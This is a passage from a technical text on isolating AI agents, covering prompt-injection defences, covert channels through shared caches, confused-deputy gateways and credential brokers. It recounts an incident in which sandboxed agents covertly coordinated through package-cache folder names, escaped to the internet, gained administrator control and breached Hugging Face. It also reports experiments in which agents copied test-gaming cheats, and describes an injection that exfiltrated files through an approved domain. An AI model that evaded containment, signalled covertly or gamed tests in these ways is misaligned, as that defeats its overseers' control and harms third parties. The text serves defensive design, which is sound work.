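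Separation can also help an agent complete more tasks while under attack. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia blocked every attack and, with each of the four models tested, completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. It raised o4-mini's completion rate on a simulated Reddit site from 36.1% to 63.9%. Injected instructions often disrupted the unprotected agent's work, but Prudentia kept them out of its planning model's context. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read untrusted text.

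The objection is strongest when the user wants untrusted text to direct the agent. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because its labels can't distinguish a genuine instruction in the file from an injected one.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse such data, and endorsement changes the data's label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But the user then has to find any malicious instruction before the agent starts, because the trusted-action policy will no longer stop the agent from following it.

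## Several agents using one service or store

Separate contexts and data labels control what passes between the tools of one agent. Two agents can also affect each other through a service they both use. Suppose the help desk gives agents A and B their own sandbox, context window and token. Both still write to the same ticket database and install software from the same package cache, which keeps copies of public packages so that the sandboxes don't have to download them from the internet. Anything that one agent can change and the other can observe connects the two sandboxes, however strong the boundary around each.

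| Shared store | What agent A can change | What agent B may observe |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Which packages the cache holds | A list of the packages, or how quickly one arrives |
| Database | Tickets and counters | Search results and the next ticket number |
| Workspace (a folder that several agents edit) | Files, file names and locks | The same files, or a refusal because A has locked one |
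| Memory store (notes that agents save for later tasks) | Notes | Notes that a search brings back |
| Log | Entries, including text from A's requests | Entries, or the size of the log |

Memory stores and logs can connect agents that never run at the same time. On Monday, agent A might summarize an invoice that contains an injected instruction and save the summary to a shared memory store. Even if the help desk then deletes A's sandbox, the summary can carry the instruction into agent B's context when B searches the store on Friday, although B has never opened the invoice.

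### Intended channels, leaks and covert channels

Staff may want both agents to read and update a list of known outages. This list is an intended channel between the agents, and its content is the danger, because a false or hostile entry reaches every reader even when the channel works as the help desk designed it.

Customers A and B are tenants of the help desk's systems, meaning customers or groups whose data a shared service must keep apart. A leak between tenants happens when the service gives one tenant's data to another, typically because an access check is missing or wrong. This can happen even if agent A does nothing unusual and agent B isn't looking for the data.

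A shared storage quota can serve as one of Lampson's covert channels. Agent A could signal to agent B by filling the quota or leaving space in it, and B could read the signal by trying to save a file. No access check has failed, because both agents are allowed to do this. The help desk can fix an ordinary leak by correcting the access check, but to close a covert channel it has to stop sharing the resource or hide its state.

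### The Asana exposure of 2025

Asana's project-management service holds the tasks, discussions and files of many companies. On 1 May 2025, Asana released an MCP server that let customers work with this data through AI applications. The first release appears to have contained a bug that could show one company's data to users at another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, according to the customer notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), so the exposure lasted almost five weeks.

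The bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The data at risk could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files. Users could reach only the kinds of objects that their own permissions covered. Asana ruled out an attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Lampson observed, leaks seldom leave a sign.

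In its notice, Asana described the cause only as a bug in its code. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), the editor Lee Neely attributed the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls. His explanation fits the reported scope, since this kind of leak would occur if the server checked whether a user could read tasks but not whether a particular task belonged to the user's company. Better tokens would not have prevented such a leak, because the users would be who they claimed to be.

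Asana took the server offline. According to the copies in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), the first public status notice described the outage as maintenance, and the notices first mentioned a bug on 16 June. The same day, Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server. It corrected the code and then reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand when the server returned on 17 June.

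Fixing the code did not remove data that had already reached other customers. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, and offered them logs to help. An agent may have copied another company's task from the tool result into a summary, a saved conversation or a memory store. Neely therefore advised administrators to examine AI-generated summaries and answers as well as the access logs.

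### How much a cache can reveal

Suppose the document converter stores every page it converts and returns the stored copy when somebody requests the same address again. Agent B requests the annual report of a small manufacturer and receives it in 20 milliseconds, whereas a new conversion takes two seconds. The report is public, so B has received nothing confidential, but B can tell from the speed that somebody else requested it earlier. Customer B may then be able to guess that its competitor is considering a purchase.

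Each query has two possible answers, present or absent. Let *X* be whatever B wants to know, *Y* the cache's answer, and *p* the probability, before B asks, that the item is present. The average information that the answer gives about *X* cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answer itself:

$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

The limit of one bit applies when both answers are equally likely. If B thinks there is a 1% chance that the report is present, a query gives at most 0.08 bits on average. Most such queries reveal almost nothing, but the rare hit is very informative.

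If the sender cooperates, every query can yield one bit. Agents A and B could agree on eight package names, and A could request a package to send a 1 or skip it to send a 0. B would then check all eight and receive eight bits, enough for one letter. A 128-bit key would need 128 names. This method would be slow for a long document but quick for a password.

Two practical details reduce the rate. If the cache downloads whatever is missing, B's own query puts the item in the cache, so each name can carry only one bit until the cache removes that item. Timing is also unreliable, and if B misreads one answer in ten, in either direction, it can receive at most 0.53 bits per query.

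The one-bit limit no longer holds if the service reveals more than presence or absence. If agents can create folders in the cache and list the folders others created, a 100-character folder name drawn from a 64-character alphabet can carry 600 bits. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated through folder names.

### One package service behind OpenAI's sandboxes

During a cybersecurity test that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes and not intended them to communicate. It later published a technical report on the incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,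 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. Some tasks needed software packages, so many containers could reach an internal instance of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Artifactory downloaded packages from outside and kept copies, so the containers didn't need to contact public registries directly. Many of the runs shared one Artifactory credential.

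This arrangement reduced each container's exposure to the internet, but it gave the containers a shared place to write. It also let them reach a service that could make requests they could not.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a file its task needs |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and begin to leave their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the notes |
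| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the notes, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and responders find that agents have gained administrator control |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board in it |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
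| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the break-in |

The shared credential let agents write files and read each other's, so they could leave the first notes without exploiting any flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI also could not use the credential to tell the agents apart, so the design had already lost both separation between agents and attribution.

In the rebuild, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the paths containing the known flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The new message board appeared less than 63 hours later. This time the agents put their messages in directory names instead of files. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could create these directories with only the permissions needed to install packages.

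The rebuild failed to separate the agents because Artifactory still gave them shared state that they could all change and list. They had never communicated through the credential. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. This may explain why they repaired the administrator flaw but left the agents a way to communicate.

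Agents could also detect one another without sending a message. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others had fetched. One agent noted in its reasoning that other users' paths were in the cache and called this important. The agents learned from this accidental leak that others were using Artifactory, and they could then build a deliberate channel there.

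More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message, which came about five hours after agents had set up a smaller board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched for the test, but about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

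### A route out, and discoveries for everyone

The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but Artifactory, the package service, did because it had to fetch packages. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make it send other requests on their behalf, turning it into a confused deputy. A firewall around the container could detect only a permitted connection to Artifactory. The agents' transitive reach, meaning everything they could affect through the services they could contact, therefore included the public internet.

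The message board then let many agents use what one had found. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them. Agents later also posted credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

A simple calculation shows why sharing matters so much for containment. Suppose each of *n* agents has an independent probability *q* of finding a way out of its sandbox, and any agent can use a method it reads about. The probability that at least one finds a way out is

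$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If the agents were isolated from each other, an average of 1.2 would get out, but if they shared a message board, there would be a 70% chance that all 1,200 could. The real agents were not independent and had unequal abilities, so these numbers don't estimate what happened at OpenAI. But testing one sandboxed agent at a time can badly understate the risk from a group that shares a store.

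Material in the store also outlasted the runs that produced it. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that required no login, and used them to regain administrator access. Other agents had made Artifactory store their own container image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the substituted image, but the image could have reached a run whose agent had never seen the message board.

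Most agents that used the board had a reason to search their surroundings. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the spread is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and so may have been easy to persuade.

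Training may also have prepared the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It found that some agents had left notes in shared systems during training, often as a memory aid or to test a system, and that others had taken these notes as a sign that other agents were present. Redwood Research suggests that training models as sub-agents may lead them to comply with peers' requests and copy peers' behaviour in general. One agent in the incident acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but went on to reason that the task was impossible and that its peers were carrying out the attack.

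### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI blocked the research containers from reaching Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. OpenAI also required a microVM for every research run there and initially denied all outgoing connections.

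In the longer-term design, virtual machines isolate high-risk code from its host. The sandbox and the wider computing cluster have independent sets of network rules, so a failure in one should not open the network. Further controls are meant to prevent a run or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except that some may use a cached internet-access service for specific tasks. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services so that they can't serve as a less protected route.

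These changes address how the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's description is less specific about how it will keep agents from communicating inside the boundary. Removing Artifactory eliminated one place where they could do so. But if several runs share a cached internet service, each run may still be able to learn what another has requested, unless OpenAI separates their cache entries. A second firewall would not prevent this, because the information never leaves the internal network.

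OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate an incident. In late June, responders had identified the message board but let the test continue.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

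The incident can't show how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour, because agents chose whether to look for the board. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents could see one another's work only through a channel the researcher provided.

Each agent received a programming problem and a private copy of its files. One test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, and it accepted any code that passed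 the visible tests.

Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the check accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it. The first cheats therefore came from the description of the check, before any agent had copied another.

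The record then had a large effect of its own. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model can therefore matter a lot. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. A model's good behaviour in one kind of team may not carry over to another.

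Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A label affects whether an agent treats the cheat as permitted, but the agent can still learn a working method from the code.

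This problem affects any system that keeps failed or rejected work in a shared workspace for agents to learn from. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. He did not test removing rejected cheats from the record, which seems the obvious next step.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. A warning that an honest agent instead wrote in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

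Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

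In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no example of cheating. A shared record of honest failures can thus make an agent more willing to break a rule.

The habit carried over most strongly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new context removed most of the effect in this test. A memory store that kept the original code might preserve more of the effect than short notes did.

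The experiments show that private files and separate sandboxes don't isolate agents' behaviour when the agents read a common record. The percentages don't predict how often agents at a help desk would copy bad work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

### Remedies for shared state

The five remedies below deal with different channels, and most systems will need more than one.

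| Remedy | What it closes | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | No channel by itself, but it makes access checks and attribution possible | Everything that all the credentials may read and write | Issuing, replacing and revoking many credentials |
| Namespace per run | Files, names and lists left by other runs | Shared quotas, response times and flaws in the service | Duplicate storage, and extra work to share anything deliberately |
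| Read-only snapshot | Messages written into the store | Signals through load and response times | Missing or outdated items, and no place to save work |
| Cache keys that include the tenant | Hits and misses caused by another tenant | Channels between one tenant's own agents, and shared load | More downloads and storage |
| Separate instances | All channels through the service's stored data, even if an agent takes over one instance | Shared hardware, networks and outside services | More memory, slower starts and more copies to patch |

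**Separate credentials** show which agent took each action and let the help desk cut off one agent without stopping the rest. They don't prevent agents A and B from exchanging notes in a folder they share. If OpenAI had given each agent its own credential in May with the same permissions, it could have more easily identified which agent wrote each note, but the notes would still have reached their readers.

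**A namespace per run** gives each run a private area in the shared service. When agent A saves `notes.txt`, the service adds A's run identity to the name, and agent B cannot open or list the file. As with state handles, the service must take that identity from the verified credential. Namespaces would have closed both of OpenAI's message boards if Artifactory had applied them to directory names and cache entries as well as files. They would not contain an agent that gained administrator control of the service.

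Namespaces also block useful sharing. Several agents working on one order may need a common folder. The help desk could give that team its own namespace, or let an agent publish selected files after a check. Either choice restores an intended channel between agents, and Vaid's results suggest that the check should examine the work itself before other agents see it.

**A read-only snapshot** is a fixed copy of the store that nobody can change while the agents run. It suits package caches, because agents need to install packages but rarely need to add them to the cache. The service must also not download missing packages on request, since that would change the cache. A service that makes no outgoing requests is also harder for agents to turn into a route to the internet.

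A snapshot may lack a package that an agent needs, and security fixes arrive only when somebody builds a new snapshot. Missing resources are a particular risk because OpenAI's agents first explored Artifactory when they couldn't get files their tasks required. An agent therefore needs a legitimate way to report that it is blocked, and its operator needs to remove broken tasks. Snapshots don't help with the ticket database, because agents have to write to it.

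**Cache keys that include the tenant** fix the converter's timing leak. The converter would store each page under both the customer's identity and the web address, so agent B's request for the annual report would be fast only if customer B had requested it before. If 100 tenants each needed the same 200 MB package, the cache would have to download it 100 times and hold 20 GB instead of 200 MB. The help desk could avoid much of this duplication by loading popular public packages for everyone in advance. This would reveal nothing about any customer as long as no customer's requests determined which packages the help desk loaded or kept.

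Each key has to include the identity of whatever must be kept separate. OpenAI was the only tenant of its research environment, so a tenant identity would have been the same for all 1,200 agents. Separating them would have required a run identity in each key.

**Separate instances** close the most channels. If each customer has its own ticket database, a missing check in one can't expose another customer's tickets, and an agent that takes over one database gets only that customer's data. A mistake like Asana's would do much less damage, provided each instance also had its own MCP server. But the help desk would lose its single queue of tickets, or would have to combine the tickets somewhere no agent can reach.

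Running a separate package service for each of tens of thousands of agents would be expensive. An operator could instead run one instance for each customer or group of similar tests and have it serve a snapshot of the packages. The snapshot would stop agents from leaving notes for one another, and the separate instances would limit the damage if agents found a flaw in the service. Agents in the same group could still signal to one another by slowing the service down, but the operator could reduce this by limiting how much capacity each agent may use.

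## Proxies, gateways and credential brokers between agent and tool

An operator can put a program between an agent and its tools to check each request, and sometimes change it, before passing it on. Suppose the help desk sends all of agent A's traffic through such a program, and the agent tries to add a note to ticket 481.

1. The intermediary receives a web request with the database's address, the action, the ticket number and the note's text. The request also carries a token that identifies agent A to the intermediary but is useless at the database.
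2. The intermediary checks the request against the help desk's rules.
3. It replaces agent A's token with a credential that the database accepts, and logs the request.
4. The database adds the note and replies.
5. The intermediary removes any credential from the reply, and may scan it for injected instructions, before returning it to the agent's program.

Step 2 can include up to five checks, and each one leaves something for the next to catch.

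| Check | Question | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Is the database on the allowlist? | Another program sends the request |
| Caller | Does the token belong to agent A? | Agent A deletes a ticket |
| Action | May agent A add notes? | The note goes into customer B's ticket |
| Arguments | Does ticket 481 belong to customer A? | The note contains a password |
| Content | Does the text look like a password? | The note is false |

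Agents normally encrypt their web traffic, so an intermediary that only relays a connection can read little more than the server's name. To check the rest, it has to decrypt the request, which works only if the sandbox trusts the intermediary's certificate. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that its sandbox's network proxy filters by the name given at the start of a connection, not by the endpoint that answers. If the allowlist includes a content delivery network, which serves many unrelated websites, traffic may reach a site that nobody approved.

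Rules about actions work better when they list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. Rashidi cites a study called ShellSieve, which searched automatically for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

Intermediaries fall into three broad types:

| | Network proxy | Tool gateway | Credential broker |
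|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | A connection or web request | A tool call with its arguments | A request without the real credential |
| Mainly checks | Destination | Caller, action and arguments | Whether the request is a permitted use of the credential |
| Adds | Usually nothing | Often its own account at the tool | The real credential |
| Returns | The reply, usually unchanged | The result, sometimes filtered | The reply, ideally without any credential |

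One program can serve as proxy, gateway and credential broker. In any of these roles, it must be the agent's only route to the tool, and the agent must have no way to alter it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, treats safeguards inside the agent's own process as a separate class of failure, because text that takes over the agent can also take over those safeguards.

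### Stolen credentials and misused ones

Most tool servers need a credential, and many of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. Only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

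A credential broker keeps the real key out of the agent's sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, according to Docker's *Credentials*, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, which is useless to an attacker who copies it. When the agent sends a request to the service the key belongs to, a proxy on the host inserts the real key.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter broker. The agent first asks for permission to make one kind of request and receives a handle that works only in its current session. For each request, the broker checks the host, path, request type and body structure. It rejects any authentication header the agent supplies and inserts the real key itself.

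Tests of CapSeal, a credential broker, used scripted prompts to try to make an agent reveal a web service's key. The key leaked in every trial of the two systems that gave it to the agent, and in no trial of CapSeal. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

Another test checked whether the agent could be made to use its credential on a host or path outside its permissions. No such request succeeded under any system, including the two without a broker. The experiment therefore shows that CapSeal prevents credential theft, but it can't show that CapSeal prevents misuse.

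The two dangers need different protections. Suppose the database credential allows every operation on tickets, and an injected instruction takes over agent A while the agent is working on ticket 481.

| Attack | Credential in the sandbox | Broker that checks only the destination | Broker that also checks the action and ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger copies the credential and uses it next week | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
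| Agent A deletes ticket 481 | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Agent A writes a false note in ticket 481 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

With a broker, the attacker has to work through agent A, so the help desk can stop the attack by ending the agent's session. Until then, the broker adds the real credential to every request its rules allow, whether the staff or the attacker prompted it.

Docker's sandbox has the same limit with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. By default, private keys stay on the host, in a helper program that signs login requests. According to Docker, any process inside the sandbox can use that program to authenticate or sign data, so malicious code can use the keys even though it can't copy them. Jin and colleagues avoid this by having the broker run the approved remote command itself, so the agent never gets a general way to request signatures.

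Agents can also misuse tools without an attacker. Rashidi describes a study of agents that took actions nobody had requested. Claude Code's rate of such actions was 0% when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Its permissions covered these actions, so a broker that checked only permissions would have allowed them.

### Hardy's compiler and the shared service account

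*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

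The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, other sensitive files in the directory would remain exposed. If it refused to write debugging output anywhere in the directory, it would block users who have a legitimate reason to put output there.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics under its own authority and should have written debugging output under the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply. The request to open the billing file would have failed under the user's authority. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

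Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy's company built an operating system on this principle, so he wasn't neutral about the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem holds even if one rejects capabilities.

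A tool gateway can use its own access rights to fetch data for an agent that shouldn't have it. Suppose agents A and B serve different customers and reach the ticket database through a gateway, which logs in with one service account that can read and change every ticket. If agent B asks for one of customer A's tickets, the database receives the request from an account with full rights and returns the ticket. To prevent this, the gateway has to apply every access rule itself, for searches and exports as well as single tickets, and one missing check can expose another customer's data.

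The gateway can instead pass on the caller's identity. It shouldn't forward the token it received, because each token should work at only one service, but it can obtain a new token that names agent A and is valid at the database. The database then applies its own rules to agent A. A still narrower design gives the gateway a capability for a single ticket.

| | One service account | Caller's identity | Capability for one ticket |
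|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B requests ticket 481 | The database returns it unless the gateway refuses | The database refuses | Agent B has no capability to present |
| Agent A tries to delete another of customer A's tickets | The database allows it unless the gateway refuses | Depends on agent A's rights | The database refuses |
| The database's log names | The gateway | Agent A | The capability, which the issuer can trace |
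| An attacker who takes over the gateway gets | Every ticket | Tickets open to callers whose tokens it holds | Tickets whose capabilities it holds |
| Main cost | Access rules duplicated in the gateway | An identity and permissions for every caller | A new capability for every task |

The shared account is popular because it is simple, and some older databases offer little else. It is a poor choice for a gateway that serves several customers because it weakens the separation between agents, the limits on their authority and the attribution of actions.

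Passing on identity doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent itself can be the confused deputy. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's account of a deputy serving two masters to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever file or tool description the agent last retrieved. Requests from both reach the database under the same identity. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." To tell the requests apart, an intermediary needs information about what influenced each one as well as who sent it.

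### Rules about what led to a request

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses attribute-based access control. Its rules refer to labels (attributes) instead of naming each agent and tool. One label records whether a source is trusted or unfiltered, and another gives a tool's sensitivity as low, moderate or high. SEAgent also records messages, tool results and tool calls as a directed graph, so a rule can cover the whole path that led to a call.

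One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity isn't low, however many steps lie between them. In the researchers' example, a web-browsing agent from an outside developer sends a hidden instruction to an agent that controls a smart lock. The lock agent has permission to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the call because the path began at the browsing agent.

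Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, which gives each app its own model. They used AgentDojo to measure attacks and API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, to measure false alarms.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with one tool | Not applicable | 5.26% | 0% |
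| False alarms, tasks with two tools | Not applicable | 18.31% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with three or more tools | Not applicable | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, an agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers note that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also expose the agent to injected instructions again.

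The perfect security score is less informative than it seems, because a rule that forbids sensitive actions after an agent reads unfiltered text will stop most injections almost by definition. It is harder to tell how many useful tasks the rule also stops. The researchers measured usefulness on other benchmarks, not on AgentDojo, where many banking tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. They tested the confused deputy only in the smart-lock case study. A language model produced the labels, with human corrections, and the labels don't change while the system runs.

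### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork's virtual machine had a network proxy with an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own API domain because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could use this domain to steal a user's files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace, which contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was an approved domain, and it didn't check whose account would receive the data. The design lost confined data flow even though the sandbox enforced all its rules.

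To fix this, Anthropic placed a second proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to its API. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for that session. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. CapSeal also targets this weakness by barring the agent from supplying authentication headers. Because the broker always supplies the credential, the agent can't choose the account.

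Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. But like other limits enforced inside the virtual machine, the proxy may not stop an agent with root. Anthropic also says that the proxy it wrote itself failed, while the hypervisor and other established components proved dependable.

Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because the entry permits every function the domain offers. If the help desk allows a code-hosting site so that agent A can download a library, the agent may also be able to create a public project there and publish customer A's tickets in it. Permitting only downloads would help, but the agent could still send data to the site by including it in the address it requests. To narrow the grant further, the help desk would have to specify the exact paths and the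 account the agent may use. It could also copy the library to an internal server and remove the site from the list.

### What an allowed service can itself reach

An allowlist also says nothing about where a permitted service can send requests. A directed graph can show this. Let *V* contain the agent *a* and all the services, and let an edge from one to another mean that the first can send requests to the second. For any set of edges *F*, the agent's transitive reach is

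$$R_F(a)=\{v\in V\setminus\{a\} : F \text{ contains a path from } a \text{ to } v\}$$

Let *E* be the set of all connections that the network and the services' credentials permit. Let *D* be the subset of *E* that the agent's requests can trigger when every service behaves as designed. The agent can therefore never reach more by design than it could after a takeover.

Suppose the help desk runs its own document converter, which now accepts only uploaded files. The converter is the only entry on agent A's allowlist. It can contact three internal services and the internet, and the internal services can't contact anything else.

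| Connection | Purpose | Can agent A trigger it by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A to converter | Convert a document | Yes |
| Converter to file store | Save the result | Yes |
| Converter to settings service | Load settings at startup | No |
| Converter to credential store | Load its password at startup | No |
| Converter to internet | Download updates at night | No |

By design, agent A can reach two services, the converter and the file store. If a malicious document compromises the converter, the allowlist still has one entry, but the agent can reach five destinations: the converter, the three internal services and the internet.

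The count treats every node alike, although the internet node represents all public servers. The graph can also grow after a takeover. For example, the converter can reach the ticket database if the credential store holds the database's password and the network permits the connection. The package service in the OpenAI incident likewise had connections that the agents' containers lacked.

The help desk can reduce what a takeover of the converter would reach by supplying the password, settings and updates whenever it starts the converter. The converter would then no longer need three of its connections, and a takeover would reach the same two services as normal use. The attacker might still be able to read other customers' documents in the file store.

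A gateway or broker that serves twenty tools gives each agent a single, well-guarded connection, but a flaw in it could expose all twenty tools and their credentials. The design by Jin and colleagues does not try to protect against an attacker with root access to the broker's machine. An operator can limit the damage by running separate brokers for different customers or for the most sensitive tools.

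### The gap between checking an action and performing it

An intermediary can check a request correctly and still permit the wrong action if something changes before the action takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open a file, and somebody makes the file's name refer to another file before the program opens it.

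Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition for browser agents that also fits other tools. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the world at the check and *s*<sub>u</sub> the state when the action happens. Write Bind(*a*, *s*) for whatever action *a* refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

$$\mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c)\neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

For example, *a* might be a click at a fixed point on the screen. If an advertisement appears there while the model is deciding, the click opens it. Agents are especially exposed to this because a model can take seconds to choose an action.

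Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found the flaw widespread. Their defence monitors the page for changes and checks it again just before the agent acts. This shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but can't close it, because an outside program can't freeze a browser page while it checks and clicks.

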